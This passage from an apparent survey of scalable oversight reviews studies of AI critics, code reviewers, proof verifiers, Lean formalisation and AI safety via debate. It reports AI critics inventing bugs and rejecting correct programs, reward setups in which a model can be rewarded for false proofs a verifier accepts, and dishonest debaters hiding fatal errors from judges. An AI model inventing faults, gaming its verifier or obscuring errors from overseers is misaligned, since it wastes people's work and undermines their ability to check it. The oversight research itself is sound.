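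The planted bugs were hard in one way, because contractors had picked ones that a critic sometimes missed. But CriticGPT had also trained on bugs that the same kind of contractor had planted in the same way. A second test used natural errors in ChatGPT's programs, which contractors had caught during ordinary work. CriticGPT's lead was smaller there, with contractors preferring its critiques in 63% of comparisons with human critiques and 63% of comparisons with ChatGPT's. These figures measure preference, not how many bugs the critiques caught, and OpenAI attributes the lead over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. The natural errors were also easier than the planted ones, since someone had already found them.

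Without the search, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs it was trained on. It could also be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural errors, partly because ChatGPT had far more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more natural errors and made fewer false complaints.

Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4, not people, graded this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. McAleese and colleagues suspect that graders disagreed too much about unaltered programs for the reward model to learn from their grades. If so, planted bugs helped by making the grades reliable, which didn't require them to closely resemble natural bugs.

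In one experiment, however, critiques made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had sampled many attempts to get a correct solution but only one critique of each, and they suspect this imbalance was the cause.

### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most were not about programming. When the critique named a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers a second time without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases.

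The 24% and the 6% come from different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding flaws. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had named a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate check that didn't select answers this way. Suppose CriticGPT named a problem in a quarter of all "flawless" answers, including every answer that an unaided reviewer would have marked down. Unaided reviewers would then have lowered the rating in 6/25, or 24%, of that quarter, and the critiques would have made no difference. Reviewers might also believe a critique that describes a problem that isn't there. Separating these effects would require showing some reviewers the same selected answers without the critiques. Even if selection explained the whole difference, a critic that picks out the answers most worth rechecking would save reviewers a lot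 of work.

### Invented bugs

One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`, so it would also open files in `/safedir_old`. CriticGPT caught this bug, though the check looks right at a glance. The same critique objected that the program opened files only for reading, and warned that this might create vulnerabilities. The task only required reading, and a beginner who acted on the warning could have made the program less safe.

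Critics that caught more bugs also reported more that didn't exist, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. CriticGPT made up fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off with the search bonus, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. Finding out would have meant repeating the whole RLHF process for each setting.

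More recent models have also invented flaws. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often rejected correct programs, with confident explanations that added requirements nobody had stated. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found that much of the apparent problem came from defective programs mislabeled as correct. Under the original scoring, the new models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct when they had to explain the fault and fix it. But 79 programs that had passed a first check of the labels turned out to be defective, and with corrected labels the rate was 5.9%.

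When Farrag asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs. They accepted about 1% of the buggy ones with either prompt, so d′ is about 4 in both cases, and asking for an explanation mostly lowered their threshold for rejecting a program. AI judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the planted bug. For short programs, the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting a flaw and describing it has almost closed. But the programs came from well-known public collections that models may have seen in training, and the best AI code reviewer described earlier still missed more than a quarter of the bugs in real projects.

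### People and critics together

CriticGPT's developers also gave contractors its critique as a first draft. The contractors often deleted complaints and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its output. The resulting reviews were substantially more thorough than reviews people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than unaided people's. For a given number of false complaints, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at any setting.

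A filter only works if people notice when the AI is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had falsified some of the ratings. Here too, the experts missed small errors more often, noticing 29% of the false ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

People can add more if they handle the cases the AI is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, while the majority vote of several human raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

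It rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found on the web, but not its verdict or reasoning. Showing them the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict made them rely on it too much, and the AI was often wrong in these cases. The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice. CriticGPT's drafts showed contractors the AI's complaints directly, which may be one reason the teams found no more than the critic did alone.

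### Whether skill on planted errors carries over

McAleese and colleagues named the difference between planted and natural bugs as one of the main limits of their method. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested it in a setting simple enough to measure exactly. They trained small language models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudokus. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then compared how often the models recognised planted errors and errors of the kind that such models make naturally:

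| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors themselves were fairly realistic, since the program that planted them could reproduce between 95% and 99% of natural multiplication errors digit for digit. But the program placed errors at random, while a model makes its own errors at steps where it gives the wrong result a high probability. A model that has learned to notice out-of-place numbers won't notice a wrong number that it rates as likely. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking work in progress, so the drop from planted to natural errors might be much smaller for a large, separate critic. CriticGPT kept some of its advantage on natural bugs.

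Researchers have since looked for more natural ways to plant bugs. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, asked AI agents to add features to programs and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. Models trained to repair these bugs did 2% better than models trained on other collections, with less than half as many examples. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) uses real repairs to train a model to turn the repaired program back into the buggy one, so the model learns to plant bugs like those programmers made. McAleese and colleagues had suggested in 2024 training models to plant bugs. Realistic bugs are probably also harder to repair, since models repaired the most realistic bugs in *BuggyMLE* least often. All three projects are about repairing bugs, however, and none shows that a critic trained on such bugs catches more naturally occurring flaws.

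### Models checking their own errors

Developers often use the same model to write an answer and to criticise it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and let 14 models continue. On average, the models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error appeared to be their own. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of a user's errors would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

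Those errors were planted. Tsui took natural errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore does little to help models catch their natural errors, probably because whatever misled the model the first time misleads it again.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in six models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Even when they couldn't see which model had written an answer, their odds of accepting a wrong one were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it was their own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of another model's errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because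 in 79% of cases it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer.

A narrower check worked better. When the fresh answer differed from the first, the model identified a visible detail that would decide between them, such as which side of the body a finding was on. It then checked only that detail, without seeing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12% of the right ones. Because the check runs only when the two answers differ, it can't catch an error that the model repeats.

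Using a different model as the checker is the simpler remedy. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as solvers and checkers and found that checking helped most when the two came from different families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. This isn't entirely bias, because strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, and the remaining errors are the ones those checks missed.

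### A trained reviewer in daily use

OpenAI went on to train a code reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, and by late 2025 it reviewed every change at the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its developers write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can open the whole project and run code, which led it to catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. The developers also accepted a somewhat lower hit rate for higher precision, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

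p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Here p is the probability that the comment is right. Suppose a real bug would take two hours to repair later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The value is positive if p is above 30/140, or about 21%. For a bug like the one in Debian's OpenSSL, even a 1% chance would justify a comment. OpenAI lets its automatic checks be much more sensitive during training, when no programmer has to read the comments.

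Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough guide to precision, because people also act on trivial comments and ignore some correct ones. Checking a comment can be hard even for an expert. Trębacz (2025) describes dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of work that they were right.

The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model. The reviewer caught a smaller share of known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. Programmers also acted on a smaller share of its comments about Codex's code (46%, against 53% for code by people). Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but these differences would be expected if a model overlooks its own errors. The test could also understate the differences, because its known bugs came from comments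 by an earlier AI reviewer and so exclude any bug that both versions overlook. Programmers have begun to treat a review without complaints as proof that the code is safe.

### What a judge must be shown to find an error

A critic can't detect some flaws from the answer alone, however it was trained. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. An AI judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

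Kumar and colleagues then had three judges check 1,100 claims with and without the source document. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, the best judge scored 0.587. With it, every judge scored at least 0.775. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document their scores were within 0.022 of each other. Reward models have the same limitation, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, where the reward models scored arguments about a passage they never saw.

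The source doesn't necessarily raise the hit rate. In a test on summaries of news articles, one judge that saw only the summary flagged nearly everything. The d′ values below follow from the rates that Kumar and colleagues report:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.6 |
| A correct summary by a person | 95% | 85% | 0.6 |
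| The article | 84% | 31% | 1.5 |
| The article and the correct summary | 93% | 70% | 1.0 |

With the article, the judge caught slightly fewer errors but made far fewer false accusations. The correct summary hurt performance, because the judge flagged true sentences that the summary didn't mention. But for questions with a single right answer, a correct answer helped the judge more than the source did. An AI model determined whether the judge's complaints matched the sentences containing errors. A second, stricter model gave hit rates about 20 percentage points lower both with and without the article, so the hit rates are less certain than the difference between them.

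A judge mainly needs the relevant part of the source. In a test on answers to questions, a judge caught 90.8% of the errors when given only the sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, and 92.7% when given the full source. False alarms were slightly higher with the shorter text. Giving the judge a wrong document of similar length was worse than giving it none, and raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer.

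Feedback from a badly informed judge can make good work worse. Kumar and colleagues had models write texts under set requirements, such as a word limit, and then revise them. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that saw only the text, the revisions met 70%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the specific requirements was nearly as harmful. Models told to revise without any feedback reached 87%, and those given a complete and correct list of the failures reached only 90%.

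## Mathematical proofs with one false step

A written proof should contain everything a judge needs to check it, so nobody has to fetch a missing source document. A false step can still be hard to see. This argument that √8 is not a fraction follows a standard pattern:

1. Suppose √8 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
2. Squaring gives p² = 8q², so 8 divides p².
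3. Then 8 also divides p, so p = 8r for some whole number r.
4. Substituting gives 64r² = 8q², so q² = 8r² and 8 divides q².
5. By the reasoning of step 3, 8 divides q.
6. So p and q share the factor 8, which contradicts step 1. Therefore √8 is not a fraction.

Step 3 is wrong, because 8 divides 4² = 16 but doesn't divide 4. The algebra in step 4 is correct, but it starts from p = 8r, which is unproven, so steps 4 to 6 prove nothing. The conclusion is true, so comparing it with a known answer would not expose the error.

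Replacing 8 with 7 (and 64 with 49) makes the whole proof valid, because 7 is prime and a prime that divides p² must divide p. With 9 instead, the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that √9, which is 3, is not a fraction.

### How mathematicians read proofs

Some philosophers and education researchers have claimed that mathematicians almost always agree on whether a proof is valid. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave six short proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students and recorded their eye movements. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that had clear mistakes, but the students did not.

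The mathematicians disagreed on the other three proofs. They split six to six on one, and five of the 12 rejected a proof that earlier researchers had considered sound. Some objections were about style, and others were mathematical, such as which definition of the exponential function a proof relied on.

The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines nearly 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring lines, which suggests they were looking for the unstated reason one line follows from the last. Someone who checks only the formulas in the √8 proof will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the inference from step 2 to step 3.

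These proofs had to be simple enough for first-year students, and critics objected that they were too short to show how experts work. Inglis and Alcock (2018) accept that research proofs are considerably longer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a referee would miss an error in a long paper.

### Hard2Verify

If experts disagree about what counts as a gap, a complaint can be correct by one standard and a false alarm by another. To address this, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave their graders a strict written standard in *Hard2Verify*. A step is correct only if it follows from what came before and properly applies every theorem it cites. Any step that builds on an earlier error also counts as wrong, so steps 3 to 6 of the √8 proof would all fail.

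GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for a proof, and the researchers kept 200 of the solutions. The 52 graders, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent about 90 minutes on each solution, and three rounds of review followed. The graders judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong, and all the errors occurred naturally. Because the graders checked every step, the benchmark can also measure false alarms, which collections of known natural flaws usually can't.

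Pandit and colleagues then had 29 AI verifiers judge the same steps. In a separate test, the verifiers had to name the first wrong step. The d′ values below follow from the hit and false alarm rates:

| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | d′ | First wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 2.4 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 2.0 | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 1.9 | 49% |
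| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22% | 10.5% | 0.5 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% | 0.9 | 1% |

GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GLM-4.5-Air approved nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues conclude that weak verifiers can't find mistakes, but some of the difference between verifiers comes from how readily they flag a step. Claude Sonnet 4 caught far fewer wrong steps than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their d′ values are close. If Claude had flagged 12% of correct steps, as Gemini did, it would have caught about 73% of wrong ones under the equal-spread assumption. GPT-4.1 would have caught only about 44% under the same conditions, so it was also worse at telling wrong steps from correct ones.

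The hit rates on steps somewhat overstate how well verifiers find errors. A flawed solution had about five wrong steps on average, many of them wrong only because of an earlier one, so a verifier that spots the first error can get credit for several. When GPT-5 judged each step, it rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but when asked for the first wrong step, it found the right one in only 63%, so a verifier can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason.

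Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Pandit and colleagues explain that such models estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which is different from whether the step is correct. Step 3 of the √8 proof does lead to the right answer. For finding the first error, on a measure that combines performance on flawed and sound solutions, the model scored 78.3 on an earlier benchmark of mostly easier problems with single final answers and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

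More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B, whose score on a similar combined measure for single steps rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. But the smaller gpt-oss-20B did hardly better with a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgments than with one, apparently because quick judgments miss much the same errors each time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in solutions from any other source. Because GPT-5 also did worst on these errors, Gemini's difficulty with them can't be due only to its having made them.

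### Verifiers that repair the proof

Smaller models are closer to the best ones at checking proofs than their size suggests. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models and two leading commercial ones on olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

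Naik and colleagues read the cases in which a small model had accepted a flawed proof and found two common patterns. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty reasoning and declared it valid. At other times it supplied a missing argument and then approved the proof as if the argument had been there. A verifier could easily supply the missing argument in the √8 proof, because changing 8 to 2 in parts of the proof makes it correct.

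One of their prompts uses this habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. An AI coding agent found this prompt and 11 others by trial and error. Using all 12, gpt-oss-120B correctly identified 137 of 140 errors (135 according to the paper's introduction). Using only the strictest prompt, it identified 108. These counts are approximate because another model wrote the descriptions of the errors and the researchers inspected only 15 of them.

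These prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and a strict step-by-step prompt from earlier work pushed most models towards rejecting nearly everything. Naik and colleagues therefore searched for a second set of prompts. They run a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accept a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected fewer correct ones, so the improvement was in sensitivity. As with the AI referees, combining different checks worked better than repeating the same check did in *Hard2Verify*.

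### One block at a time

Long proofs are also harder to check because a verifier has to remember exactly what earlier results said. In one AI solution to an olympiad problem, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later step treated this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

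Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, caught this error by having a language model rewrite the proof before checking it. The method has four steps:

1. The model divides the proof into blocks. Each states in ordinary language what it assumes, what it concludes and why, and which other blocks it uses.
2. It checks each block separately, taking the conclusions of the other blocks as given.
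3. A further call to the model decides which complaints are serious enough to count.
4. The whole process runs several times, and one confirmed complaint in any run is enough to reject the proof.

In the example, the block with the later step appears next to the exact wording of the earlier result, so the mismatch is easy to see. The block method caught around 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs. Asking the same model to judge the original proof eight times caught about as many, but the block method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

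The block method had a clearer advantage on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later disclosed an error, with 109 known errors in total. The block method caught more of these than direct judging, though both still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Barkallah and colleagues also tested both methods on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems on which expert referees had agreed. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the block method found 66% of the 24 errors and direct judging found 54%, a difference of about three errors. The two methods had almost the same precision (77% and 76%).

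A model that rewrites a proof to make it clearer can introduce errors or remove the one it was supposed to expose, much as the small verifiers did when they filled in missing arguments. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the original and rewritten proofs and patch the differences. For the research problems, they also check that the proof addresses the assigned problem.

### Checking the criticisms

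A developer who trains a proof verifier has to reward it for something. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with proofs that experts had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). Their verifier lists the problems it finds and then predicts the score. At first its reward, provided it used the right format, was

R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

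The formula ignores the list of problems. Suppose an expert gives the √8 proof a 0. A verifier that also gives it a 0, because it thinks the algebra in step 4 is wrong, earns the full reward for a false complaint. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on experts' grades of such criticisms. It judges whether the problems exist and whether they justify the score, and the verifier's reward became

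R = R_score × R_meta

If the meta-verifier scores the criticism of step 4 as 0, the reward drops from 1 to 0. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier itself measured that quality, after the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it, so part of the gain may reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

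Shao and colleagues argue that checking a criticism is easier than finding an error, and they used this to replace human labels. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the errors it reports. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed error, the proof is labeled correct. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown out. The labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. But if the verifier always misses an error, the flawed proof would enter the training data labeled as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept the error.

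The verifier then served as the reward model for a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. If the self-assessment's criticisms are sound, a correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment reports the flaw and nothing if it rates the proof as correct. The model therefore earns more by reporting flaws that the verifier can detect, but a false proof that the verifier accepts as correct can still earn the full reward.

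Wen and colleagues demonstrated this danger with human raters, so it matters that experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified real faults in its work.

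### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules instead of estimating whether a step looks right. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows by those rules from definitions and results it has already accepted. To get from "7 divides p²" to "7 divides p", the author can cite a theorem about primes, but must also prove that 7 is prime. No such proof exists for 8, because 8 isn't prime, so Lean rejects step 3 however well the rest of the proof reads.

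Proof checkers work well with AI models that make things up. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so it is much easier to trust than the model.

Proofs in Lean need more detail than ordinary proofs, because Lean also rejects correct steps whose justification the author hasn't spelled out. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude turned the theorem's proof, whose first version ran to 129 pages, into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Readers who trust Lean only need to check that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, not read the whole proof.

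### The right proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't do that last check, because it has no access to what the author meant. These two formal statements differ only in the declared type of a and b:

```
theorem t (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
theorem t (a b : ℤ) : a - b + b = a
```

The second statement is true because ℤ stands for the integers, which include negative numbers. The first uses ℕ, the whole numbers from zero up. In Lean, subtracting one number in ℕ from another must give a number in ℕ, so any result that would be negative becomes 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 2 − 3 + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3, so the first statement is false.

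An author who picked ℕ by mistake here would find out, since Lean would never accept a proof. The same slip is more dangerous when it makes a statement easier to prove. Suppose a bank wants to show that its program never lets a customer overdraw an account, and someone writes:

```
theorem safe (balance withdrawal : ℕ) : balance - withdrawal ≥ 0
```

Lean accepts a proof at once, because no number of type ℕ is below zero. The theorem holds even when a customer with 2 dollars withdraws 3, so proving it verifies nothing about the program. With ℤ the statement would be false, which would reveal the missing condition that the withdrawal is at most the balance. A condition that can never be met has a similar effect, because Lean will then accept any conclusion.

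The overseers described in earlier sections must therefore check the statement, and they have the same weaknesses here. The statement is much shorter than the whole proof, but an error in it can be a single character, and overseers may be less suspicious once the checker has accepted the proof.

### Two Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP

For Fermat's theorem the formal statement needs little more than whole numbers and powers. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 involve more definitions. The result concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the *determinant* and the *permanent*, which Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains differ only in their signs. For a table with rows a, b and c, d they are:

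determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of even large tables. The theorem implies that circuits for the permanent, over ordinary numbers, must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Anthropic's version is a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's version has 440,000 lines.

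*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, notes that Lean has checked every inference in Anthropic's files but can't check whether the theorem proved there is the one in the paper. A premise might be missing or a definition might have changed, and only a reader can find this out by comparing the two.

Some such errors would become obvious when someone tried to prove the theorem. If the formal definition of the permanent had included the determinant's minus signs, the theorem would be that determinants are hard to compute, which nobody could prove. An error in the definition of a circuit could be worse. If circuits couldn't reuse an intermediate result, the theorem would cover only a weaker way of computing, and Lean could accept a proof that left the real question open.

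In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and a proof has to use a different formula. Anthropic's paper covers all *fields*, a class of number systems that includes these, so its formal statement can't be that the permanent is hard in all of them.

Having two formal versions helps guard against a misstated definition. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. If the companies also wrote their definitions independently, both versions are unlikely to contain the same misstatement unless the models tend to make the same mistake.

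### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A proof checker can also verify a program, in which case the statement being proved has to describe what the program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

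The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzz testing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it fails. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Ordinary fuzzing tries only some of the possible inputs and can miss the one that causes a crash. A proof covers every input up to a set size, including any rare ones that cause a crash.

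According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers write into the code).

These bounds don't cover larger inputs or any part of a library that the 239 entry points don't reach. Most desktop computers and phones use other kinds of processor, which run different compiled code. A real machine may also behave differently from the model.

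A proof that a program won't crash doesn't show that its results are right. In the payments program from the first section, such a proof should fail if the loop reads a thirteenth payment, because that is a memory error. It would succeed if the loop averaged the payments instead of adding them, unless an assertion checked the total. Debian's altered OpenSSL could also have passed, since it generated weak keys without crashing.

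## Debate in theory: when one false sub-claim overturns an argument

Lean can't check a claim that nobody can state formally, such as "this contract protects the buyer." A person has to judge the argument for it, and that argument may be far too long to read. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to judge it with very little reading. They hoped that an honest AI debater would lead the judge to the one false claim in its opponent's argument, so the judge would need to check only that claim.

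One example is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose an AI system, Alice, says there are 26 because she has counted 91. Her opponent, Bob, asks for the count in each half. She answers 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second half, and Alice has to split it again. After about seven rounds, only 91 is left. The judge sees that it is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. With a million numbers, the debate would take about 20 rounds, and the judge would still check only the additions and whether one number is prime.

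Alice can't avoid this, because if her total is wrong and her two halves add up to it, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. If her total is right and she answers truthfully, Bob has no error to point to. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

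The judge needs to read very little. In the version of debate described in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation and Bob names one step that is wrong. If there are s steps, each with two inputs, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which encode Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is 23 bits.

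These results assume that Bob knows where the error is. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob could count the primes in each half himself. They described their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as something to test in each setting.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

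Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without finding any. A dishonest Alice says the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he would need to know roughly where the factors are, and finding that out could take an impractical amount of computation.

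A general recipe works for any false conclusion F. Alice picks a statement A that neither side can confirm or refute and argues in two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two steps is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice then defends each step in the same way with a new statement. The number of steps doubles each round, but only one is ever false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and Bob knows only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

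It wouldn't work to let Bob win by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides' probabilities could be very close. In one, the largest disagreement on any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

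Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find an error if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either short enough for the judge to check most of it, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many errors. They didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it is unclear how often such flaws are too hard for experts to find.

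One way round the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which mentions contracts and laws in which a misplaced comma cost millions of dollars, proposes a protocol that does this. Bob reads the whole argument, and the judge looks at only a small, fixed number of places. Bob can now find the flaw, because every step is simple. But the debaters' work grows with the length of the argument, and for many questions the argument is too long for even an AI to write.

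### Putting probabilities on the parts

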